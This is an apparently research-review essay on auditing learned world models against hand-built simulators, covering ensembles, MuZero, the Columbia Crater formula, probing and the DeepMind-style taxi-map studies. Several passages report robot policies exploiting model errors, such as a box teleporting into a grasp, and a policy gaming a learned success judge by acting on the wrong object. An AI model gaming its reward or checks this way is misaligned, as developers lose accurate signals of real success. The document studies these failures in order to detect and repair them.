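Another approach is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task from different starting weights or samples of the data. Their predictions tend to differ more where they had little data, so a large difference is a rough warning of a coverage gap.

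PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, simulates each candidate sequence of actions with several networks and averages the predicted rewards. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Averaging reduces the influence of an error in one network, unless the others share it.

MOReL (2020) is stricter, because it trains on a fixed set of recordings and can't try things out to correct its mistakes. It measures disagreement as

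u(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖,

where f_i(s, a) is network i's prediction of the next state. If u exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to a state that it can never leave and that carries a low reward. Other methods subtract a penalty proportional to the uncertainty, so the agent trains on r(s, a) − λu(s, a) instead of the predicted reward r(s, a). A larger λ makes the policy more cautious, but it can also rule out good actions that nobody recorded.

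MBPO (2019) limits how far errors can build up by starting each rollout from a state the agent visited in the real environment and predicting only a few steps ahead. If the chance that the model and reality separate at any one step is at most ε = 0.001, the chance that they have separated is at most 0.5% after five steps and 9.5% after 100. Short rollouts help much less if a single step is badly wrong.

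Ensembles also can't be used to detect an error that every network learned from the same data. If the recordings came from drivers who could feel a wet floor, every network would wrongly predict the same short stop, so the disagreement and the penalty would both be close to zero.

### Why MuZero stays close to its own policy

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own likely moves rather than the next screen. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared this model with the true rules of the games Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. They trained 20 to 30 copies of MuZero on each game.

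MuZero's model predicted future reward least accurately for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate about the better policies that the same agent learned later. An agent can't reliably use such a model to tell whether a very different way of playing would be better.

MuZero can still plan well because its search rarely strays far. At each point, it tries the action with the highest value of

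Q(z, a) + c·P(a | z)·√N(z) / (1 + N(z, a)).

Here Q is the estimated value of action a in latent state z, P is the probability the policy network gives that action, and c is a weight. N(z, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N(z) is the total for all actions. The search rarely tries actions with a small P, so it mostly avoids the places where the model is inaccurate.

He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same P. To test the model alone, they also replaced the search's learned value estimates with random rollouts in the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search with the true rules. Even with the guidance restored, planning in the model improved only modestly on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not at all in Breakout.

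These results come from three small games without randomness, so they may not carry over to other learned models. But they illustrate how staying near familiar behaviour both protects the agent from the model's errors and limits how much the agent can improve. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, didn't face this trade-off because people can write down a complete world model for board games, and it searched with the exact rules of Go, chess and shogi.

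### Robots trained in video world models

Hou and colleagues describe how learned models in robotics have gone from checking proposed actions to serving as the whole training environment. This gives robot policies much more opportunity to exploit the models' errors.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy learned from scratch inside a video world model with 1.4 billion parameters, without first imitating a person. The model was initially trained on 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot moving and handling things without a set task.

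The policy learned two exploits. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand pulled the box towards it from a distance with what the researchers call an "invisible force".

The researchers then ran the policies that had exploited the model on the real robot, recorded what happened and trained the model further on those recordings. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data in total. In sample rollouts from the final model, the box no longer teleported or moved without contact.

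A policy trained in the patched model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that only imitated demonstrations lifted it in 7, and with so few attempts that difference doesn't show which policy is better. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded in only 1 of 10 after training in the same patched model. It also learned more slowly there, so its poor result may not be due to further exploits.

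The robot never succeeded when a small latent model replaced the large video model. The small model was also overconfident. Its spread-to-error ratio, the variation among its sampled predictions divided by their error, was 0.275, against 0.665 for the large model. A penalty based on that variation would have given too little warning of its errors.

Similar problems occur when training starts from a policy that already works. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that several policies partly collapsed during further training in the world models used for comparison, choosing actions that made little sense in reality but earned high predicted reward. It recommends stopping training early, based on real trials, or penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty resembles MuZero's guidance. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead gives heavily hallucinated parts of a rollout less influence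 on training. But exploitation doesn't always spoil the result, as World-Gymnast's gains on a real robot show.

A video world model usually needs a second network to judge from the images whether the robot succeeded, and a policy can exploit that judge even if every predicted image is correct. *CriticHack* (2026) tested this with a policy for opening a drawer. Training against a learned judge raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also made the policy act on the wrong object more often. The judge scored real successes higher, but it also scored some wrong-object failures above the policy's other failures, so training replaced some of those other failures with wrong-object ones. The same effect appeared with a second judge and on a physical robot.

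The fix was to edit the recorded images to put any object the instruction hadn't named back in its original place, and then score them again. If the score stayed high after the edit, the judge wasn't responding to the wrong object's movement. In a hand-built simulator, a few lines of code can check which object moved, but someone still has to think to check.

### Do the exploits differ?

Exploits in physics engines tend to come from a specific rule, such as how the engine chooses a time step or corrects an overlap, and they usually work again under the same conditions. The robot exploits in the learned model looked more like a result appearing without its cause. A hand in a lifting pose was probably holding the box in most of the relevant recordings, so the model drew the box in the hand even though the hand had never grasped it.

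The striking exploits of both kinds were easy to notice once somebody watched. In a hand-built simulator, software can also check the numbers for problems such as total energy rising while no motor is running, or two solid objects being in the same place. With a video world model, someone has to examine the images or train another network to do it. But numbers help only if somebody checks the right one, and Feldt's first clue was that the scores were too good. Less visible exploits of either kind may go unnoticed until the policy runs on real hardware. They are probably underrepresented here, because researchers tend to pass on the stories that surprised or amused them.

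Learned and hand-built models differ more clearly in how they are repaired. An engineer who corrects a collision rule corrects it for every object that uses the rule, though other errors may remain. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who asked an evolutionary algorithm for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. It put all the atoms at the same point, so the physicists corrected their energy model. The next solution broke another physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

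A learned model has no collision rule to edit, so its developers usually need new recordings of the behaviour that the model got wrong. Those recordings may fix the error only in similar cases. Collecting them also means carrying out the exploit in the real world, which was practical for a humanoid robot reaching towards a box that didn't move. But if a driving policy learned that the car in front disappears when it accelerates, nobody could safely collect those recordings on a public road.

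## How are hand-built simulators audited, and what escapes the audit?

An audit of a hand-built simulator aims to find faults, such as an incorrect collision rule, before a policy exploits them or a safety case relies on them. It involves three tasks: listing the model's variables, rules, parameter values and assumptions, detecting wrong predictions, and tracing each error to the part of the model that caused it.

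All three tasks are easy for the braking simulator, which has only one friction constant. Working simulators have far more parts, and an auditor may never think to test braking on a wet floor.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers usually organise an audit as verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the program does what its designers specified, and validation checks how well its predictions match the real world. Accreditation is a formal decision to accept the model for a stated use. One current standard for this work, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), has 43 requirements, most of them for record-keeping.

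Engineers check the code first. They confirm that the program contains everything in the design and nothing else, then estimate its numerical errors, for example by halving the time step and seeing whether the stopping distance changes.

Conservation checks test a simulator on cases where the correct answer is already known from physics. For example, a frictionless weight on a spring should keep the same total energy. Karl Sims's virtual creatures exploited an integrator called Euler's method. Under this method, with steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that bounces once a second gains 0.4% in energy at every step, or 48% in the first second. With steps half as long, it gains 22% in that second. The error shrinks with the step, so the auditor can trace it to the integrator rather than to the weight or the spring.

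Next, engineers compare predictions with measurements. NASA calls the range of inputs for which the two agree the "domain of validation". When they disagree, engineers often adjust the model's parameters until they match, which can hide an omission. Suppose a simulator leaves out a vehicle's 0.1-second brake delay. From 10 m/s on a dry floor, it predicts a stopping distance of 7.3 m, but the real vehicle needs 8.3 m. Lowering the simulated friction coefficient from 0.7 to about 0.62 makes the prediction match at that speed. But from 5 m/s, the adjusted simulator predicts 2.1 m and the real vehicle needs 2.3 m.

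*RAFL* (2026) suggests that something similar happens with soft robots: parameters fitted to one robot's shape may absorb effects of that shape and work less well for other shapes. *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (2026) defends such fitting on the grounds that a few adjusted values can stand in for many omitted details. It advises researchers to decide which behaviour the model must reproduce and how many real experiments that requires. The adjusted braking simulator, for example, is fine for a vehicle that always brakes from 10 m/s.

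Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to find which ones matter most. *RoboBuilder* (2026) includes a small example with four simulated robots that AI agents had designed to cross obstacles. In the official runs, each robot passed between three and six obstacles. The researchers then ran each robot ten more times per obstacle, with starting positions shifted by up to 2 mm, commands delayed by up to 50 milliseconds and the battery setting varied by up to 5%. Each robot passed only two to four of the obstacles in all ten runs. But like domain randomisation, sensitivity analysis can vary only the inputs the model already has.

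Accreditation depends on a declared intended use. Oefinger and colleagues explain that a simulator must be accurate enough for that use but doesn't need to be as realistic as possible. Under NASA's standard, developers state the intended use at the start and record the permissible uses once they have tested the model. Anyone who later wants to use the model compares their purpose with that record. If they go beyond the permissible uses or the tested range, the results must carry a warning that states what type of limit was exceeded, by how much, and what the consequences are likely to be.

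The standard doesn't set a minimum level of credibility, and NASA projects don't have to follow it unless a directive requires them to. It requires engineers to record the model's assumptions, but only recommends that they record which significant physical effects they left out of the uncertainty analysis.

### Why a complete list isn't enough

The contents of a hand-built simulator are easier to list than those of a trained network because people wrote them down. Its behaviour is also easier to trace, because an engineer can test a sensor model or a tyre model separately, or change one rule and rerun the same test.

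A complete list of what a simulator contains doesn't show that nothing important is missing. Consider two braking simulators, one with a wetness variable set to "dry" and one with no such variable. They make the same prediction for every dry floor, so both pass every conservation check and every comparison with dry-floor measurements. To find out that the second one lacks something, an auditor has to test it against a wet floor or think of wet floors independently.

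NASA (2026) warns in the handbook to its standard that what a model leaves out can matter as much as what it contains. It also notes that many commercial tools are largely black boxes, so someone who only has a licence to run the program may not even be able to list what it leaves out.

### The same tests in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested one driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The system, PeVi, warns a driver about pedestrians but doesn't brake. The researchers kept the scene very simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

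An algorithm searched each simulator for dangerous scenarios by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, speed and direction. It produced 400 scenarios per simulator, all of them collisions or near misses. The researchers counted a scenario as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They found 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, so the simulators appeared to agree on the total. The researchers then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one.

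| Result in the other simulator | 229 violations from PreScan | 236 violations from Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Still a violation | 78 | 212 |
| Still dangerous, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| No longer dangerous | 106 | 24 |

Only 34% of the violations found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. The results also suggested different explanations for PeVi's failures. In PreScan, most violations involved a car travelling faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. In both simulators, PeVi failed in every scenario where the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

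Some disagreement between the simulators was likely because the algorithm had chosen each scenario for being dangerous in one of them. That selection favours scenarios that the simulator's quirks make more dangerous, just as choosing the policy a model scores highest out of 100 favours policies it overrates. But selection alone doesn't explain why many more violations carried over in one direction than in the other.

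Running the tests in both simulators was a good way to detect a problem, since conflicting predictions can't both be right, but finding the cause was much harder. The estimated time to collision, which depends on the simulated sensors, differed by about 3.5 seconds or more in 30% of the scenarios moved from PreScan and 49% of those moved from Pro-SiVIC. The pedestrian's distance from PeVi's warning area was much more consistent. This points to the sensors, but Borg and colleagues also suspected PeVi itself and the way the simulators move cars and pedestrians. The pedestrians also looked different, with PreScan using a man who swung his arms as he ran and Pro-SiVIC using a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter.

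The researchers ruled out lost messages as a cause. PeVi's software was too slow to receive about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages, but they repeated each scenario 20 times and found that the losses hadn't affected the results. They didn't test a real car, so they couldn't tell which simulator was closer to reality.

Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and relying mainly on results that hold in all of them. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this for lane-keeping software. Two general-purpose simulators used together, with priority given to the failures they agreed on, predicted failures in a digital twin (a simulator built to match a particular system) better than either did alone. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the simulators leave nothing out. If neither includes wet roads, their results can match on every test and still be wrong for rain.

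### Defaults, solver settings and size

Even when engineers can inspect and change a simulator's settings, tracing a failure can be difficult. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines robot tests in RoboTwin, a benchmark that uses the PhysX physics engine. In a task where a robot places a can in a basket, the study found 37 attempts by one policy in which the contact calculation went wrong and the can shot away. The can's speed typically jumped by 5.7 m/s within a few milliseconds.

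If all of that increase happened in a single 4-millisecond step, the can accelerated at about 145 times gravitational acceleration. A simple check on the can's speed would catch this. But the benchmark's success check recorded 21 of these attempts as failures and 16 as successes, so anyone who saw only the scores would have attributed these results to the policy.

RoboTwin leaves on a PhysX setting that carries information about each contact from one step to the next. When the researchers switched it off and replayed the recorded actions, the fault appeared in only 2 of the 37 attempts. In another set of replays, they left the setting on but gave the solver more iterations, and 14 of the 21 failures became successes. However, one of two failed attempts that had never shown the fault also succeeded with the extra iterations. Changing a setting from the first step can alter everything that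 follows, so a better result doesn't prove that the setting caused the original error. Changing it just before the can jumped would be a fairer test.

This kind of search is harder in larger simulators. Twenty on/off settings have more than a million combinations. Some values may also be defaults that nobody chose deliberately, as can happen with friction in MuJoCo.

Errors can also pass from one model to another. NASA's handbook describes a telescope analysis in which a thermal model predicts temperatures, a structural model uses them to calculate how the telescope bends, and an optical model uses both to calculate the image. A blurred image could therefore come from an error in any of the models or in how engineers transferred data between them. NASA recommends applying the standard to each model separately and then to the combined system.

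### The impact model used for Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam from its external fuel tank hit the left wing. Engineers had to estimate the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. To predict how deeply the foam might have penetrated the heat-resistant tiles, they used a formula called Crater, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) printed in its report:

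p = 0.0195·(L/d)^0.45·d·ρ_P^0.27·(V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4)·ρ_T^(1/6))

p is the depth of the damage, and L, d and ρ_P are the foam's length, diameter and density. V is the foam's speed at right angles to the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The formula is derived from a 1966 equation for damage by tiny meteoroids.

Few models are easier to list. Everything in Crater fits on one line, and its tested limits fit in a short table:

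| | Tested or validated range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4–2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density | 1–3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The Board's best estimate was that the foam was 400 times larger than the pieces used to test Crater, and at most 640 times larger. The model still produces a prediction at that size. For pieces of the same shape, density and speed, tripling the diameter triples the predicted depth.

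In this case, Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces, and because they knew it left out the tile's stronger lower layer, which they expected to limit the damage. But nobody had tested whether Crater still overestimated damage from large pieces, and the Board considered its precision unknown outside the validated limits.

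The wing failed at its leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon and not covered in tiles. The engineers had a similar formula for this material, but earlier tests had calibrated it only with ice. It predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate. On one possible path, the foam would hit the edge at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that it wouldn't go through because foam is less dense than ice.

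Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the Board concluded that the foam critically damaged the leading edge and that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for assessing debris damage. The accident doesn't show how accurate Crater's prediction for the tiles was, because the critical damage wasn't to the tiles.

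NASA developed its standard partly in response to the disaster. Under it, a result like this would now need a warning that the foam was 400 times larger than anything in the tests, but that might not have been enough. The engineer who ran Crater already had reservations about using it for this foam, and according to the Board, the analysts never fully presented their assumptions and uncertainty to the mission's managers.

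### Looking outside the model

Crater's developers hadn't tested larger debris because they believed it could never hit the shuttle. Hazard analysis and records of earlier flights could have corrected that belief, but an audit of the formula wouldn't have.

Hazard analysis starts with the harm and works backwards. For a driving simulator, an analyst might ask how the car could hit a pedestrian, list the possible causes, and check whether the simulator can represent each one. The list would probably include someone crossing away from a crosswalk, which Uber's driving system didn't allow for. SOTIF, a road-vehicle safety standard, takes a related approach by treating conditions outside a system's declared operating limits as a source of risk, even if no component breaks. But hazard analysis depends on what people can imagine, so analysts also need evidence from real use.

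NASA had some of that evidence. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights with usable images, and according to a log entry from Columbia's last mission, a piece measuring 26 by 10 inches had damaged wing tiles on an earlier flight. Engineers had come to treat such damage as a routine maintenance issue rather than a reason to test larger pieces.

*RoboBuilder* shows how real observations can extend a simulator. Its AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, began with MuJoCo models based on published data about the robot's parts, with no friction values or motor curves taken from real runs. The agent then fitted the simulator to five rounds of filmed runs and added missing physics one change at a time. The paper lists the real observation that each of the first additions explains, so a later auditor can see why it is there. But filmed runs, like Uber's trips through Tempe, can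 expose a gap only if they include a situation where it matters.

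## Can a learned world model be audited?

Hansen and Wang's learned model contains 350 million unlabeled numbers, rather than the named parts an auditor would find in a hand-built simulator, such as a friction value or a collision rule. Auditing it still involves listing, detection and tracing.

### What a tester can read from a learned model

Wang and colleagues checked how much state feedback learned models provide. For each of the 163 systems in their collection, they recorded what information another program could request while the model was running.

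| Information available while the model runs | Systems, out of 163 |
|---|---|
| State of the robot, car or camera itself | 65 |
| Sensor-style output, such as depth or lidar | 45 |
| Reward, or a signal that the task has ended | 20 |
| Named states of other objects, or physical parameters | 6 |

Some papers gave too little detail to decide, so the first three counts could be somewhat higher. The last row matters most to an auditor because it covers things like the speed of a nearby car or the mass and friction of a box. Wang and colleagues define this category strictly, excluding depth maps, latent vectors, and object labels that developers used only for training.

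The six systems include TrafficBots, which tracks each road user as a separate item with a type, and OrbiSim, which computes positions, speeds and contact forces in one module and draws the images in another. These systems are readable because people chose which quantities to represent. But people can also leave a quantity out, which is the main weakness of hand-built simulators.

With most other models, a tester has to run a separate vision program on the generated images to estimate where things are. If the estimate looks wrong, the error could come from the world model or the vision program.

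### Probing a network for a map

If a model doesn't output its state, researchers can look for it inside the network with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the network's internal numbers. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, probes a model of the block-pushing task Push-T for the agent's location, the block's location and the block's angle.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore recommends a stricter test, in which researchers edit the internal value and check that the rollout changes as intended and that random edits don't have the same effect.

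Experiments with taxi routes show how much these choices matter. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The networks predicted the next turn, which makes them closer to policies than to world models, but the researchers tested whether the networks had learned the street map. The usual tests suggested they had. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

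However, predicting legal moves can be very easy. The researchers give the example of a game like Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore used a harder test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should allow the same onward routes from both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on random routes scored 0.50, the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on nearly shortest routes scored 0.05. When the researchers drew a map from the random-route network's output, some streets pointed in impossible directions and others crossed over each other.

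Detours also led to invalid routes. The researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 6% when they replaced 10%.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-route network and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the taxi's position inside the network to a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 200 trials, the network chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% after edits that used random intersections.

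The network made illegal turns because it sometimes lost track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can override it. This happened most on long rides still far from their destination. Such states made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that had produced the tangled map. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

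So researchers can sometimes trace a learned network's errors to a specific cause. But here they had the true map to compare against, and Manhattan has a finite number of intersections. Nobody has a similar list of everything that could affect a robot in a kitchen. The networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes did have poor maps, with only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections meeting the same 90% standard. An auditor who saw only the routes couldn't have told which networks lacked a good map and which one had a good one but struggled to use it.

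### Probing for physical laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned Newton's mechanics. They trained the network on simulated solar systems until its predictions were accurate, then trained it further on a small set of examples showing the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed only those few examples to predict forces. But this network's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law differed between parts of the data.

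*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) offers one explanation, based on a simplified version of the experiment. When a network received a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler did. It represented Newtonian forces only when researchers cut its input to two time steps. An ellipse works well for an undisturbed planet, so a test on ordinary orbits wouldn't distinguish the two methods. But if something knocked the planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would no longer match its path.

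Video models contain some physical information too. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that physical variables are easiest to read in a network's middle layers and get harder to read towards the output. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes can also predict from a video generator's internal states whether a video is physically plausible. A model may therefore contain useful information about physics even if its videos break physical laws. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have also changed some models' predictions by editing the models along directions that probes found.

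But a probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. To probe the braking model for wetness, an auditor needs examples labelled "wet" and "dry", so someone must already have thought of wet floors. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the network lacks the information, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

### Warning signs during a rollout

An auditor can detect some errors without knowing what is inside the model. Hansen and Wang developed three warning signs that software can calculate during a rollout, without knowing the correct answer:

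- **Re-encoding error:** The model predicts a latent state ẑ and turns it into an image, and then the encoder turns that image back into a latent state. The error is u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖. It tends to be large if the image contains something unlike the training data.
- **Unstable denoising:** The model starts from random noise and refines its prediction in several steps. If the prediction keeps changing in the later steps, the past frames and the action probably give the model little guidance.
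- **Disagreement between random seeds:** The software repeats the prediction with the same past and the same action but different starting noise, and measures how much the results vary.

Fast movement raises all three measures even when the prediction is good, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the amount of movement in the scene. They tested the measures on about 9,000 short clips not used in training. Each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the clips.

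Part of that correlation may come from movement. Rollout error is compared with a baseline that repeats the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves. The warning signs are also divided by the amount of movement, so less movement makes them larger. In a related test of detecting rollouts that did no better than the frozen frame, the measures scored between 0.92 and 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the amount of movement alone scored 0.93. The measures had a clearer advantage in detecting when the model ignored the action, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for movement.

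The clips all came from simulated tasks that the model had trained on, so the correlation may be lower in unfamiliar settings or for real robots. Some evidence suggests that re-encoding error is higher in unfamiliar scenes. On ten new tasks, the error averaged 3.86 before the model trained on any data from them and 0.98 after it trained on all five kinds of new data.

Disagreement between seeds also needs careful interpretation, because some events really are unpredictable. If a model simulates a fair coin toss, its rollouts should disagree.

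### Why a confident model can still be wrong

None of these warning signs would reveal the missing cause in the braking example. Drivers braked gently when they felt a wet floor, so every recorded hard stop took 7.3 m.

An auditor now asks the model to predict a hard stop on a wet floor that looks dry. The image looks ordinary, so the re-encoding error is small. The data contains many hard stops from similar images, all with the same result, so the denoising settles quickly. Every seed predicts a stopping distance of about 7.3 m, but the real vehicle needs 51 m.

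Searching the training data wouldn't help, because neither the image nor the action is unusual on its own. Testing the model on recordings kept out of training wouldn't help either, because they come from the same drivers and contain no hard stops on wet floors.

Hard stops with a real vehicle on randomly chosen floors could reveal the error. If 2% of floors are wet, the auditor needs 149 stops for a 95% chance of seeing at least one long stop, since 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.95. An auditor who already suspects water can wet a floor and test it with a single stop.

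### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose a ladder of evidence for learned models used to test policies. A model must satisfy each level before moving to the next.

| Level | What developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video is realistic and stable. This alone says nothing about whether the model can judge a policy. |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different rollouts. |
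| L2 | Predictions are valid within a declared training envelope and time limit, and the system refuses requests outside them. |
| L3 | Testers can detect failures at and beyond the boundary and tell whether the simulator or the policy caused them. |
| L4 | Within the declared limits, good results in the model predict good results in reality. |

Tracing errors is mainly a task for L3. Oefinger and colleagues tried out the lower levels by comparing the driving models Vista and Epona, using 400 clips and eight types of manoeuvre. A separate network estimated the car's path from each generated video.

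| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Video score (distance from real footage, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of rollouts that followed the commanded manoeuvre | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Rollouts that ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

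The estimated paths have an average error of 0.77 m on real clips, but the differences between the two models are larger than that. The models differ in design, training data and size, so the test can't show why their rankings reversed.

The limit of 1.8 m is half the width of a typical US lane. Staying within it for longer doesn't show that a model is accurate, because the researchers compared each path with the command and not with what a real car would have done. A model that showed a car following a commanded curve perfectly on sheet ice would get a perfect score. The time limits are also short. In the braking example, a hard stop from 10 m/s takes about 1.5 seconds on the dry floor and about 10 seconds on the wet one, so neither model's limit would cover the wet stop.

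Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only part of L2. They didn't compare predictions with measured vehicle motion or test whether either system could refuse unfamiliar requests. They also didn't test L3, which needs records of real failures that are hard to find.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

If a car leaves its lane in a learned model, one way to trace the failure would be to repeat the same actions with a real car on a test track. If the real car also leaves its lane, the policy chose bad actions, and if it doesn't, the world model was wrong. Hansen and Wang's separate tests of the encoder, the response to actions and longer rollouts could then narrow down which part of the model failed, but they wouldn't identify a faulty rule that an engineer could correct.

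Common tools for explaining neural networks don't fill this gap. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) compared what these tools produce with the evidence that road-safety standards require. One standard, ISO/PAS 8800, describes a chain of cause and effect from a triggering condition to an error in the AI system, but a popular tool called SHAP produces only a ranked list of inputs. In one failure of a driving policy, SHAP ranked the actual cause, a change in brightness, eighth.

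The researchers disturbed the policy's input in seven ways, including fog, rain and darkness. A method for linking causes to effects connected only three of the seven to changes in the car's path. The researchers also trained a system to diagnose the disturbance from its effects, but it was right only about 30% of the time, no better than always naming the most common disturbance. These experiments tested a driving policy, not a world model, but tracing an error through a large video network is unlikely to be easier.

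### Can anyone measure the reality gap?

Developers can check a learned world model against real results. The Veo study and *WorldOracle* compared learned models' predictions with results from real robots, and *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven studies that compare a learned model's assessments of policies with results from outside the model. Oefinger and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they argue that engineers can measure a hand-built simulator's reality gap, while a learned model's is "immeasurable" because the model generates futures that nobody has recorded. Their own L4 requires developers to measure how well results in the model match real ones.

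Hand-built simulators also predict events that nobody has recorded, as the Crater formula did for Columbia. For either kind of model, an auditor can directly measure the gap between predictions and reality only in situations that someone can safely stage.

Engineers can extrapolate further from tests of a hand-built model than from tests of a learned one. If a physics engine predicts stopping distances correctly at 5 and 10 m/s, the formula v²/(2μg) gives engineers a physical reason to expect a good prediction at 15 m/s on the same floor. They have no such reason with a network trained only on speeds up to 10 m/s. FourCastNet's forecasts of cyclones unlike those in its training data showed the same limitation.

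Learned models therefore need more real trials, spread over more situations. Suppose an auditor runs 300 paired trials and the model misses no real failures. The auditor can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1% of failures in trials of that kind only if all 300 trials were real failures. If just 30 were, the upper limit is about 10%. Neither figure applies to situations unlike the ones in the trials.

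The evidence also has to match the model's intended use. Yu and colleagues find that researchers often use weaker evidence, such as realistic video, to support stronger claims about planning or training. They recommend extra tests for models used to train policies, including tests of whether a policy exploits the model's errors.

### Where learned models are easier to check

An auditor with access to the training data can search it, for example by counting how many recordings show hard braking or looking for combinations of actions and places that never occur. Hand-built simulators have no comparable record of where their rules apply unless engineers wrote one. But Hansen and Wang's results suggest that simple counts aren't enough. The number of frames per task predicted hallucinations only slightly better than guessing, with scores of 0.53 to 0.60. The distance to similar examples predicted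 them better, at 0.73 to 0.81, but not as well as the warning signs from the model itself.

Developers can also test a learned model easily by keeping some recordings out of training. Hansen and Wang set aside 3 million frames. Software gives the model the start of each recording and the actions that followed, then compares the model's prediction with the rest of the recording. To run the same test on a physics engine, developers would first have to work out the positions, masses and friction values in every recorded scene.

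Repairs can also be quick, as Hansen and Wang showed by adding 50 episodes for each new task. The model's images of ten familiar tasks improved slightly too, from 38.3 to 39.7 dB, but the extra training included those tasks.

But retraining can change any of a network's predictions, so the auditor has to check the repair and repeat earlier tests. Automated tests cost little to repeat, but trials with real robots are expensive. If runs aren't repeatable, the auditor also can't easily tell whether a different result comes from the repair or from chance. Wang and colleagues found little evidence on whether learned models give repeatable results when testers fix the random seed.

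### Which kind is easier to audit?

The answer depends on the task, and for detection it also depends on the conditions.

| Audit task | Hand-built simulator | Learned world model | Easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the contents | Engineers can read the variables and rules if they have the source code | Few systems report objects, and probes find only what people look for | Hand-built |
| Detect errors in well-recorded conditions | Somebody has to rebuild each recorded scene | Software can compare predictions with held-out recordings | Learned |
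| Detect errors in unfamiliar conditions | Known physical laws provide some checks | Warning signs may help if the situation looks unfamiliar | Hand-built, where the physics is well understood |
| Detect a cause that nobody listed or recorded | Needs real trials or somebody who thinks of it | Needs real trials or somebody who thinks of it | Neither |
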